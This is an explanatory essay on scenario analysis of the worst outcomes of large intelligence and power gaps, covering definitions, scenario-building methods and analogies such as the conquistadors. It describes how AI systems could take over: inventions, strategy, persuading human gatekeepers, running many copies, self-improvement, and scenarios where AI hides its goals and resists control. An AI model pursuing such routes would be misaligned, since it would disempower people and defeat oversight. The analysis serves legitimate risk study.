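# Scenario analysis of the worst outcomes of large gaps in intelligence and power

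## What are intelligence and power gaps, and what can scenario analysis say about them?

Scenario analysis is a way of thinking about a future that nobody can predict. Analysts write several accounts of how events could go, check that each is consistent, and ask how today's plans would fare in each. Military planners developed the method during the Cold War to think about nuclear war, and oil companies and climate researchers later adopted it. Some researchers now apply it to a newer worry, that one party might come to far exceed all others in intelligence or power. That party might be an AI system, a small group of people who command AI systems, or a state. The researchers try to work out which of the possible outcomes are worst, and which of those people should guard against first.

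Neither "intelligence" nor "power" has a settled meaning, and some of the disagreement about these futures comes from people using the words differently.

### Intelligence and power

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, looked for what a long list of definitions had in common. Most treated intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with its surroundings, and tied it to the agent's success at some goal and its ability to adapt to different goals and settings. Combining these features, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not mention learning or understanding because an agent without them would fail in most environments anyway. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they stress that an intelligent agent copes with possibilities that nobody could wholly anticipate.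 A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else therefore has little intelligence in this sense, because it does not succeed in a wide range of environments.

Some definitions of intelligence count only what an agent achieves with limited time and resources. Legg and Hutter reject that restriction in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), calling it either superfluous or wrong. Under their definition, a system that outperforms people only because it runs on a warehouse full of computers is still more intelligent than they are.

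There is no consensus on this or any other definition of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six candidates, including IQ scores, learning efficiency and the ability to predict, and prefers a seventh, which combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Chen also borrows a test from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought such a definition should be judged by how well it serves its purpose, since no fact would make it right or wrong. Legg and Hutter's definition does well on that test here, because it applies to people, animals and machines and ties intelligence to getting things done. It is much less useful for measuring intelligence. Many people expect AI to surpass humans, but Chen complains that no one can clearly explain how wide the gap is or would be. An intelligence gap, then, is a large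 difference between parties in the ability to reach goals by learning, reasoning and planning, and what counts as "large" is a matter of judgement. One party may also be far ahead at some tasks and behind at others.

The ambiguity of "power" causes more problems. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two senses. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and money, land and technology all add to it because they help with almost any goal. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. It can be benign, as when a basketball coach has power over players who have agreed to the training and benefit from it. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination. On some accounts, one party dominates another merely by being able to control it, even if it never uses that ability.

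When one person gains power-to, others can gain it too, whereas domination always has a loser. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power-to by growing rich, and the patients who recover also gain it. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to, so the argument "AI systems will gain power, therefore humans will lose it" shifts from one sense to the other. Bales does not think this removes the worry, but the argument needs further steps to connect the two senses.

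Bales also distinguishes three ways of losing power: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent daily lives, with food, shelter, company and some meaning. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These losses can occur separately. For example, humans might keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy as they pleased, leaving humanity with no say in most of what happened. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this would count as disempowerment.

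A power gap here means a large difference between parties in their ability to bring about what they want, including against the will of others. The definition applies whether or not the stronger party does any harm.

### Four gaps

Bales examines the gap between AI systems and humans, probably the one most people think of first. The systems would be more capable than people in many fields and perhaps more numerous, and people would already have put them to work in armies and economies.

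In a second case, a few humans use AI systems to gain power over all other humans. Bales mentions this possibility and sets it aside. The two groups may be about equally intelligent, but one has more power because it controls the AI systems. Safety work that made AI systems obey their owners perfectly would reduce the risk of AI systems seizing power, but could increase the risk of their owners doing so.

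Large power gaps can also open between states. Such gaps are not new, and they do not always rest on force. Critics have accused both the US-backed Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative of being ways to wield economic power over other countries. An intelligence gap could widen these differences if one country's AI systems improved its weapons, industry and diplomacy faster than rivals could respond. The citizens of the leading state may not share in its power if a small group controls it.

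In the last gap, humans are the more powerful side. People already decide where farmed animals live, what they eat and when they die. If some AI systems turned out to be capable of suffering, the people who ran them would have even more control over them, because they could copy, alter and delete them at will. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer, but the possibility means that a future in which humans stay in control wouldn't necessarily be good. It also makes the first gap harder to judge. Bales remarks that if AI systems had moral status and outnumbered people, a society in which they held most of the influence might be just, though it wouldn't follow that people should want to create one.

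### Scenarios, forecasts, threat models and risk registers

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, offered as a possibility and not a prediction. It can be broad or very detailed. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that began an AI scenario planning programme in 2024, uses "AI scenario" to mean any possible pathway of AI development and deployment that covers both the technology and the society around it.

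Scenarios do a different job from other documents about the future, such as forecasts. Take the theft of a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system. In an invented scenario, thieves copy the weights of the leading system in 2028. Within a year, several criminal groups are running versions without safeguards, and an alarmed government takes over the remaining AI companies. By 2031, a dozen officials control the only advanced systems still in lawful use. A forecast on the same subject would give the probability of a single event, such as a 15 per cent chance that thieves will copy the weights of a leading system before 2029. Events can later count for or against the forecaster, but the forecast doesn't describe what would happen after the theft.

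A threat model describes a specific harm and the causal path that leads to it. For example, an attacker bribes an engineer to copy an AI system's weights onto a drive, retrains the system to drop its safeguards, and then uses it to break into the computers that run a power grid. Security engineers like the format because it shows each step where somebody could intervene. (Convergence Analysis uses the term more loosely, for any AI scenario with a catastrophic or existential outcome.) A risk register is a table in which an organisation keeps track of the risks it knows about. One row might list theft of weights, with a likelihood of 2 out of 5, an impact of 5 out of 5, the head of security as owner, restricting copying as the action, and the next review in March. A register is good for making sure that someone acts on the risks it lists, but it doesn't help with risks that nobody has entered.

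A detailed scenario is nearly always very unlikely, because every added detail is one more thing that has to come true. It is more useful to ask whether futures of that general kind could happen and what they would require. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, the think tank founded by the strategist Herman Kahn, advises making a scenario plausible where possible without keeping to the most conventional or probable events. History is full of sequences of events that few observers would have believed in advance, and many of them seem plausible now only because they occurred.

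### Deep uncertainty

Much of scenario analysis would be unnecessary if analysts could attach a trustworthy probability to each kind of future. They could multiply each future's probability by its harm and work down the list from the largest product. Deep uncertainty prevents this. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, took the term from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about climate policy. They use it for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following three things, which are how the parts of a system interact, what probabilities to give the key inputs, and how to value the outcomes.

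Rankings of the worst outcomes of intelligence and power gaps can easily change when estimates of probability or harm change, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an analyst scores human extinction at 100 units of harm and a lasting world dictatorship at 20, and gives them probabilities of 1 and 10 per cent. Multiplying harm by probability gives 1 for extinction and 2 for dictatorship, so dictatorship ranks first. A colleague who thinks extinction has a 5 per cent chance gets 5 and 2, which reverses the order. Someone else accepts the first analyst's probabilities but scores dictatorship at 5 units of harm, because people might one day escape from it. The results are then 1 and 0.5, and extinction again ranks first. If the probability and the harm could each be too high or too low by a factor of ten, the true product could lie anywhere from a hundredth of the estimate to a hundred times it.

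Experts may still disagree about the size of a risk after long discussion. Convergence Analysis cites a forecasting tournament on existential risks, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute released in 2023. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, debated for months, but their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction did not converge. Both groups still ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Forecasters may therefore agree on a rough ranking of risks even when they disagree about the probabilities, but agreeing on the top risk is only a modest help in deciding how much to spend on it.

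Lempert and colleagues give further reasons to distrust probabilities for the far future. Experts underestimate how often events will surprise them. When many parties have a stake in a decision, as with climate change, each tends to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants. Expert panels also have a discouraging record. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer had a panel describe the year 2000, and seven of eight specific projections failed, including mining on the Moon and control of regional weather.

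Still, the same researchers accept that when its assumptions hold, weighing outcomes by their likelihood is the only logically consistent way to decide. It has worked well in engineering and finance. An analyst who refuses to call any future more likely than another has no grounds for prioritizing a plausible danger over a far-fetched one of equal size. Deep uncertainty makes a ranking by probability times harm fragile, but some guesses are still better than others.

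### From Kahn to the computer

Herman Kahn brought scenarios into planning in the 1950s at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He reportedly took the word from Hollywood. By setting out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, he convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) explains that he saw no need for probabilities because he meant the stories as hypothetical. The process was complex, and according to Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, it had nearly died out by the 1970s, particularly in the military. Business helped to revive it. Pierre Wack began to develop scenarios for the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, and the oil shock of 1973 led other large firms to look for something better than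 straight-line projections. When oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, Shell responded more nimbly because its managers had already thought through such a collapse. Most of the evidence that scenario planning works comes from Shell, and this famous example is only an anecdote.

Planners of this school usually stopped at three or four stories. Lempert and colleagues objected in 2003 that any such handful is arbitrary and gives planners no systematic way to compare policies. They proposed having a computer generate hundreds to millions of futures, then searching those for the ones in which a plan fails. The aim was a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is best in none. Planners in defence, government and business had already used the basic approach, but the 2003 study was the first to apply it fully to long-term policy, with sustainable development over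 the twenty-first century as the test case. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts the approach with the habit of using models to describe a single best-estimate future. *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) brings together the theory and practice of what had by then become a family of related methods. Planners have since used these methods for water supply, transport and energy. In 2024 Convergence Analysis still described scenario planning as underrepresented in AI safety.

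Applying these methods to gaps in intelligence and power involves four tasks. Analysts must first generate possible futures, including ones nobody has thought of yet, because a danger missing from the list gets no attention, however bad it is. They must then judge how bad each future would be, which means comparing extinction with permanent tyranny and with suffering on an enormous scale. They must also judge how likely each future is, if only roughly or by comparison with the others. Finally, they must choose what to do first, using a rule that people can apply even if they disagree about the probabilities and the harms.

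## When does an advantage in intelligence become power over others?

To make another party do what it wants, a more intelligent party has to turn its better thinking into something the other cannot ignore, such as weapons, money, allies or control of essential machines. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), sets out the usual argument that AI systems would do this, then lists the gaps she sees in it. In her version of the argument, superhuman systems either overpower humanity quickly, through extraordinary inventions or scheming, or gradually gather resources until people no longer decide much.

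Both versions rely on some mix of better technology, better strategy and persuasion, many fast copies, and AI that improves AI. Each route has obstacles.

### The routes and what can block them

A party that invents a better weapon or power source can threaten others with it or grow rich by selling it. But someone has to test the invention, manufacture it and put it to use, and better thinking speeds up only part of that work. Grace points to the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the famously brilliant John von Neumann worked on it. She thinks it is a mistake to expect one system somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society at making weapons.

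Slow experiments limit even a very fast thinker. Suppose a research project takes twelve months, six spent thinking and six waiting for results. An AI system that thinks ten times faster would cut the project to 6.6 months, and an infinitely fast one would still need six. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement, either because people already do them nearly as well as possible or because chaos limits what anyone can predict, as in long-range weather forecasting. Grace guesses that many important tasks leave a lot of room, but she considers the question open.

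Strategy and persuasion need much less equipment. A party that understands its opponents can work out whom to bribe, which quarrels to encourage and when it can safely break a promise. A small edge may be enough, since winning a contest only requires being better than the opponent. But opponents adapt, especially if they have similar tools. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with everything else unchanged. Human gatekeepers, the officials and managers whose approval a plan needs, can also refuse to cooperate, and they have good reason to if they can't tell what an AI system's goals are. However, an AI system can try to persuade the gatekeepers too, which weakens this protection. In one of Grace's futures, AI systems have no property or vote, but they plead their case as an oppressed minority so movingly that people are always in danger of handing them power.

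AI systems could also gain power through numbers. A trained AI system is a file, so its owner can run thousands of copies at once, whereas a human organisation of that size takes years to recruit and train. The copies need chips and electricity, which usually belong to someone else. Grace adds that the total amount of new thinking matters, as does the share that serves the systems' own aims. AI systems that were together slightly more capable than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they matched a million modern civilisations. While the systems work for their owners, the profits go to the owners, so running many copies may first make a few humans very powerful.

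AI that improves AI could strengthen all the other routes. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems. Grace accepts that such a feedback loop is possible but argues that finding one is not evidence of an intelligence explosion, because technology already helps to improve technology without causing one. Each round of improvement also needs chips, electricity and experiments, and the easy discoveries may run out. If several developers improve their systems at about the same speed, none of them would necessarily gain much power over the others, but people without such systems could still fall behind all of them.

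### Why the weaker side is in danger

A weaker party is usually safer than its weakness suggests. The stronger side needs its work or cooperation, so the weaker side can do some harm by striking or refusing to pay taxes. Even when it is losing, it can retaliate by burning crops, sabotaging machines and killing soldiers. Courts, elections and rival powers may also restrain the stronger side. A large enough power gap can remove all of these protections. Machines do the work, retaliation no longer hurts the stronger side, and no institution can enforce a decision it dislikes. The weaker side's treatment then depends on what the stronger side wants.

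David Hume argues in *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, that people have rules of property and fair dealing only because the rules are useful to them. Nobody would have thought of such rules if everything were abundant, and they lapse in a shipwreck or a famine. He then imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume says the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". *Hume on Resentment*, a scholarly article on the passage, interprets Hume as saying that true society includes only those who are roughly equal, because their interests help to settle the conventions that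 create duties of justice.

Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position. He wrote that superiority over the peoples he calls "Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine that these peoples were in it too, and led Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". A group may therefore act as if its advantage were total when it isn't, and abandon gentle treatment as well as justice. Hume also thought that men, if united, had enough force to keep women in something like slavery, but that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" and share in men's rights. He credits women's charm and social skill, but men's disunity also mattered. If AI systems or their owners disagreed among themselves, people outside these groups might likewise find allies within them.

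The comparison with AI fails in two ways. People would be building the stronger party and would have some chance to shape its aims before the gap opened, while Hume's creatures have always been weak and never had a say in what their masters were like. Hume also assumes that the stronger side is human and capable of compassion. An AI system might have no compassion, which would remove even the weak protection he allows.

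### The conquistadors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) suggests that a small party can dominate a much larger one with quite a modest advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war and a plague, and took the emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannons. All three relied on local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies.

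These cases suggest that a conqueror need not start with more power than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo attributes the victories partly to technology, but doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training would have taken Mexico. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of conquest. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for more than a century. An AI system would therefore not need overwhelmingly powerful weapons to take control. It might advise one human faction, help it defeat another, and somehow end up as the real ruler.

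Readers objected that the conquests owed much to disease. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that limited the lesson to times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a talk titled *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. Afonso's case answers the objection better, because he succeeded without a plague or a civil war. Kokotajlo chose his third case by predicting that the period would contain another such conquest and then looking for one, which partly answers the charge of cherry-picking. However, he is not a historian and calls his explanation a guess.

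Even if he is right about the history, the conquests are poor evidence about intelligence. He says the invaders had more experience and better equipment, and there is no sign that they were cleverer than the people they conquered. He suggests that an intelligence advantage might give an AI system the same benefits as experience, which is possible, but the conquests are not evidence for it. An AI system would also start inside its opponents' territory, on computers they own and could switch off, and unlike the Aztecs, those opponents would have long discussed the danger. In another respect, the analogy understates the danger. The conquistadors enslaved the people they defeated, which gave them a reason to keep many of those people alive, and a conqueror with enough robots would not have that reason.

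### Is capability power?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that AI may prove as transformative as electricity or the internet, both of which they count as normal, but they argue that capability isn't power. A new technology has to pass through invention, innovation and diffusion before it changes much. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that runs on it (innovation), and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers (diffusion). By this account, most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions. Narayanan's slides on the paper add that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful. A system could score extremely well and give its owner hardly any new power, because hospitals, armies and ministries take years to adopt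 it.

Critics have mostly accepted that AI will diffuse slowly but objected to calling it "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting a gradual path, over the next few decades, to systems that could replace people in much of what they do. If that reading is correct, slow diffusion would delay the gap and give institutions time to respond, but it doesn't rule the gap out.

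Less reassuringly, slow diffusion also gives an advantage to any organisation that adopts a technology much faster than the rest, for example in one year when most take ten. An AI developer is well placed to do this because it can use a new model in its own research without first having to persuade customers to adopt it.

Grace doubts that intelligence by itself gives much power over others. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and she thinks humans dominate other species largely because they share and accumulate discoveries. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. Even within one society, intelligence brings less advantage than people assume. She cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which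 falls far short of domination.

The argument about shared knowledge may favor AI systems. Grace herself guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with each other. Whether they could use these abilities to gain power would then depend on what society allowed them to do, such as own property, sign contracts or hold office.

She also thinks that people often compare AI systems with unaided humans, when the systems would face humans equipped with the latest AI tools. An AI that made art on its own would have astonished people in 2015, but it would hardly have been faster than a human using the image generators of 2022. If the same holds in other fields, people would lose control more slowly and have more chances to stop the process. Corporations are more capable than any individual, seek power, and have different goals from the public,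 yet people usually keep them under some control. If AI would be harder to control, one possible reason is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. Corporations staffed mostly by AI systems might lose that safeguard.

Grace still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she finds no good argument that it is overwhelmingly likely.

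### Trade instead of conquest

A party strong enough to destroy a weaker one may still do better by trading with it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses this possibility to argue for giving AI systems legal rights. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between humans and a moderately powerful AI whose goals conflict with theirs. If one side attacks while the other does nothing, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so both attack, even though leaving each other alone would give them 6,000 in total.

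If the two sides trade instead, each earns 3 from a small exchange that both keep to, and they can then trade again. After 1,667 rounds each has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. Salib and Goldstein argue that for the AI to trust such bargains, the law must let it make contracts, own property and sue those who damage it. Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium in which a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and suggest that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each round is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of 3s adds up to 3,000, which is less than a successful attack would bring.

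Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why a superior AI might want something from people. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty is slower, but charges $300. Alice hires her, because doing the return herself would cost $500 in lost work. Likewise, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, to save its chips for something more valuable. But if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would do better to take the power supply that people need to live and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, let humans "starve in the dark". They expect that a more capable AI might escape this shortage, for instance by inventing fusion reactors, but the next shortage could also be of something people need.

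The terms of any peace also get worse for the weaker side as the gap grows. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and in which each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both gain from any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If the stronger side instead has a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 per cent, it can expect about 93 per cent from fighting, and will accept peace only if the weaker side settles for less than 7 per cent.

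Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But these human groups could hurt each other, and neither could simply take the other's labour. Comparative advantage gives a stronger party a reason to want the weaker party's work, but not to pay for it, and the conquistadors used force. The trade argument is therefore strongest while the gap in power is moderate. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails against an AI so powerful that it would suffer no real losses in a war and gain nothing from trade. To keep moderately powerful systems from reaching that point, they would pair the rights with legal duties and withhold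 any right to self-improvement or reproduction.

### How large is the gap in 2026?

Measures of AI capability have improved, but the newest systems are becoming too capable for them. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) then added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so this measure cannot show how far ahead the newest systems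 are. A long horizon also does not mean a model is dependable, since it still fails half the time on tasks of that length.

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The share could rise a good deal without research going much faster if projects still had to wait for chips and experiments. Neither the share of work led by AI nor the speed of research measures the money, machines or legal authority that AI systems could use without a human's permission.

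## How are sets of scenarios built?

Whether a lead in AI turns into lasting power over other people depends on many things, including who holds the lead, how big it is, and whether the systems do what their owners want. Nobody knows how these will turn out, so scenario writers must assume an answer to each. Planners call each of these uncertain features a parameter, and the possible answers its values. Most methods for building a set of scenarios combine the values of several parameters. Others start from a particular harm or follow a single story in detail.

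### The two-by-two grid

The simplest sets vary one parameter. Convergence Analysis gives the example of three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek: AI matches human abilities in about five years, it does so in about twenty, or business continues as usual.

Planners often list the relevant uncertainties, choose two that are both important and hard to predict, and take the two extremes of each. Pairing the extremes of one with those of the other gives four combinations, and the planners write a story for each.

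Suppose the two parameters are the size of the lead in AI and whether the leading systems obey their owner. If the lead is large and the systems obey, the owner can impose its will on everyone else. If the lead is large and the systems disobey, they may impose their own will instead. A small lead with obedient systems leaves rivals in some kind of balance. A small lead with disobedient systems probably leads to a series of accidents, but no system is strong enough to use them to take control. An advantage of this method is that a group can produce the four scenarios in an afternoon and remember them afterwards.

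This grid leaves out everything that isn't on its two axes. It doesn't distinguish a company from a government, or a dictatorship that lasts ten years from one that lasts forever. A planner with ten uncertain parameters could draw 45 different grids, and could only choose between them by judgement.

Examining parameters one at a time does not solve the problem, because the best value of one can depend on another. Convergence Analysis combines Korinek's three dates with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. A planner who considered each parameter separately might prefer twenty years to five, and easy safety to hard. But if safety is easy, five years could be better, because the benefits arrive sooner. The same review estimates that people can reason unaided about roughly four to six parameters at most. Hua and Belfield reached that limit in a study of EU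 competition law, where five parameters produced 486 combinations. They went back to examining the parameters mostly one by one, and so missed the effects of combining them.

### Morphological analysis

Analysts can handle more parameters with morphological analysis. They list the parameters and their possible values, generate every combination, remove the inconsistent ones and group the rest into a few types. They don't have to read every combination because they mostly check pairs of values. Four parameters with four values each give 256 combinations but only 96 pairs to check, and each impossible pair rules out 16 combinations.

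*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), has the largest number of combinations. They chose 14 parameters, including the speed of progress, the type of developer and the strength of international rules. They report a total of 47 values for these parameters, but the multiplication they print uses 46 and gives 15,116,544 combinations. They reduced these to four scenarios.

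They did so with a survey that asked people, from newcomers to AI safety researchers, to rate the likelihood of each value and its impact on society and security. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. The team then averaged the ratings for pairs of values and used k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar numbers, to sort 1,120 pairs into four clusters, each of which became a story. In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward and AI develops slowly. In "Accelerating Change", technology companies take over power from states. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many AI systems interact and become hard to control. In "Emergence", a centralised project makes a sudden leap in capability during an arms race. This last scenario came out as the least likely of the four and the most damaging.

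The reduction from 15 million to four is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody assessed the 15 million. The respondents rated single values, and the algorithm used only averaged pairs. Averaging is also a poor way to find the worst cases, because a pair can never score worse than the worse of its two parts, so two mild conditions that would be disastrous together still look mild. For example, human-level AI had an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51, and a competitive race towards powerful AI had 0.50 and 0.55, so the pair gets an impact of about 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.53. If the likelihoods are probabilities, 0.53 is impossible, since two things cannot be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen at all. If the two were independent, the figure would be 0.28.

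Convergence Analysis objects instead that the clusters can be no better as predictions than the expert opinions they are based on. Kilian and colleagues admit that experts have a poor record in forecasting AI, and offer the scenarios as an outline of what is plausible. The list of parameters may be more useful for that purpose than the four stories.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used fewer parameters in 2025 and worked with whole combinations of them. It started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI policy. It kept nine that seemed fairly independent of each other and set aside the rest, mostly because they were causes or results of those nine. Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For instance, automated AI research counts as achieved if AI agents could make the whole process of AI research and development at least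 three times faster.

Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations of answers. The team struck out pairs and triplets of answers that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes, and showed drafts to a panel of 20 outside experts. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, but some of the experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the team wrote both endings.

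The published set, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. It arranges them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many control the most advanced AI. This is close to a two-by-two grid, although the search behind the scenarios used nine parameters. That seems reasonable, since readers need a simple overview even of a complicated analysis.

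British officials have used a similar method. In 2023, they and more than 70 experts defined five uncertainties for their first set, each with two extremes, giving 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces that set. It scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: capability, access to the best models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The officials rewrote all the stories and added a more hopeful one to balance risks with opportunities. They assume no new action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against each future. They give no probabilities.

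In two of the new scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most mental work. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, but the systems have hidden goals, resist control and already run critical infrastructure.

Six scores from 1 to 5 allow 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios must leave most of them out. Only one scenario has the most capable systems, and in it people cannot control them, so none of the five has equally capable systems that reliably obey a small group or a single government. Transformation Economy comes closest, with generally safe systems and two US companies dominating the market, but its AI is less capable and the damage is mostly economic. The Government Office for Science's reason is that it expects safety measures to lag further behind as capability grows,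 which may well be right. But a department could test its plans against all five scenarios without having to consider how it would respond to a tyrant who controls highly capable AI.

### A worked example

A small invented example makes it easier to see what the method finds and what it loses. It has five parameters:

- The leader may be AI systems, a small group of people, one state or several rival blocs.
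- The lead may be a matter of months, a matter of years, or decisive. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that the leader could dominate all rivals and they could not undo it.
- The leading systems obey their developer, or they don't.
- The resulting situation is reversible, or it isn't.
- Those in power take the interests of the weak into account, or they don't.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, and three rules remove some of them. AI systems that lead in their own right are presumably not obeying their developer, which removes 12. Several rival blocs cannot each have a decisive lead, which removes 8. A decisive lead is by definition one that rivals cannot undo, so it cannot be combined with "reversible". This last rule applies to 16 combinations, but the first two rules have already removed six of those, so it removes 10 more and leaves 66.

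An analyst might pick out the worst scenarios by looking for futures that are irreversible and in which the powerful ignore the interests of the weak.

| Leader | Combinations left | Irreversible, weak ignored | Of these, with a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Small group | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| One state | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Several blocs | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 66 | 19 | 5 |

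Three of the five combinations in the last column are familiar worries, in which either AI systems rule, or a small group or a state rules with the help of obedient AI. In the other two, a group or a state has a decisive lead although its systems don't obey their developer. This could happen if the systems obey somebody else, such as officers who secretly added their own instructions, or if the people at the top are in charge only in name and don't know it yet.

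The remaining 14 bad combinations involve no decisive lead, so an analyst who searched only for world domination would miss them. In four of them, several blocs share power, but most people are no better off than if one bloc had conquered the world. Each bloc might automate its army and economy, stop needing most of its own citizens, and be too strong for the others to make it treat those citizens better.

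The example doesn't rank the 19. Small groups have six combinations and AI systems have three only because the first rule removed the obedient half of the AI cases, so the counts don't mean that small groups are twice as dangerous.

### How pruning can delete the worst cases

The first rule also removed an important possibility. People could hand over one decision after another to obedient AI systems until no human understood the decisions well enough to take them back, so "AI systems lead" and "the systems obey" can both be true, although they sound contradictory. This is a form of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step without any seizure of power. The rule removed three irreversible combinations of this kind in which the weak are ignored. The second rule removed two more, in which rival blocs jointly dominate everyone else. In total, rules that seemed like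 plain logic removed five of the 24 such futures.

Analysts looking for dangers should record which scenarios they exclude and why. The Centre for Future Generations published its reasons, so outsiders can check them.

The team deleted some scenarios because of relevance. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, lead to no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy and the set had to stay small. (The pair of answers the team printed for this deletion describes the opposite case, presumably by mistake.) Such a future is fairly good, but anyone worried about a few people controlling everything would want to see it, because many people in it have access to powerful AI.

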